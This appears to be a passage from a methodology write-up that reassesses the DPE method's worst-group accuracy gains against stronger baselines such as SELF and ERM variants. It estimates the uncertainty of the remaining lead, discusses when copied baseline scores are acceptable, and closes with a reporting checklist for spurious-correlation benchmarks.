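We begin by putting all methods in one label setting. DPE used no group labels for fitting but did use them for selection, so its competitors may do the same. SubpopBench's ERM scores 69.1 in this setting too, and the gain stays at 25.0 points. Next we replace that baseline with stronger ones:

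| Baseline | Its WGA | DPE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, SubpopBench | 69.1 | 25.0 |
| ERM\*, To and colleagues | 77.9 | 16.2 |
| ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 8.6 |
| SELF, LaBonte and colleagues | 93.0 | 1.1 |

SELF is the closest match to DPE, because both fit the final layer on validation images. SELF used only half of those images, while DPE's final version used all of them, which if anything favours DPE.

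The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the lead. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which have 642 test images each, a lead of 1.1 points is about seven images. If we treat the two scores as independent and include the variation between seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from about −1.6 to 3.8 points. A paired test on the saved predictions could narrow this interval.

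The remaining lead is about one point and could be due to chance. The base networks also differ between the two studies, but To and colleagues removed this difference in a separate comparison by training ordinary ensembles on the same features as DPE, with group-balanced data. The best of these ensembles scored 93.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 89.6 on CelebA, while DPE scored 94.1 and 90.3.

On two other datasets in the original label setting, DPE leads SELF by 0.7 points (CelebA) and 0.2 points (MultiNLI). DPE is therefore about as good as the best earlier method with the same labels. That is a respectable result, but a much smaller improvement than 25 points. Better evidence for DPE's central idea comes from an experiment in which To and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class. Increasing the number from one to 15 raised WGA by an average of 3.7 per cent of its starting value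 across four datasets.

Waterbirds may also have little room left for improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested an ERM network on birds against plain grey, and it reached 95.5 per cent. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got only 85.6 per cent from a similar reference model without backgrounds. They suggest that methods scoring above 85.6 per cent may have overfitted the benchmark. But the two results differ by about ten points, so it is at least as likely that their reference model was poorly tuned.

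### When copied scores are good enough

Rerunning every baseline with a full hyperparameter search can take thousands of training runs, more than all but a few research groups can do for each paper. Scores copied from earlier papers are acceptable when the splits, group definitions, pretrained weights, label budget and selection rule match and the searches are of similar size. A researcher can test whether the setups match by rerunning one of the copied baselines. If the new score agrees with the published one within error, the other copied scores are more credible.

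Methods that retrain only the final layer take much less compute to rerun, because the features are computed only once. To and colleagues report about two minutes per prototype on most datasets, and the second stage of GSR took between five and fifteen minutes. A paper that proposes such a method can therefore easily include DFR and class-balanced retraining on its own features.

### A reporting checklist

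| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, splits and number of groups | Comparing a four-group CivilComments score with a 16-group one |
| Group labels used for fitting and for selection, listed separately | Crediting the method with the benefit of extra labels |
| Backbone, pretraining data and ERM training recipe | Counting a better starting network, or test subclasses seen in pretraining, as a gain |
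| Number of settings tried for each method | Beating a baseline that nobody tuned |
| Source of every copied score, down to the table | Mixing protocols or implementations without noticing |
| One strong, simple baseline rerun on the same features and labels | Crediting a new idea with what any retraining would achieve |
| What the ± covers, and the size of the worst test group | Mistaking a handful of images for progress |
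| Averages only over datasets where all methods have the same metric | Letting an average accuracy stand in for a WGA |
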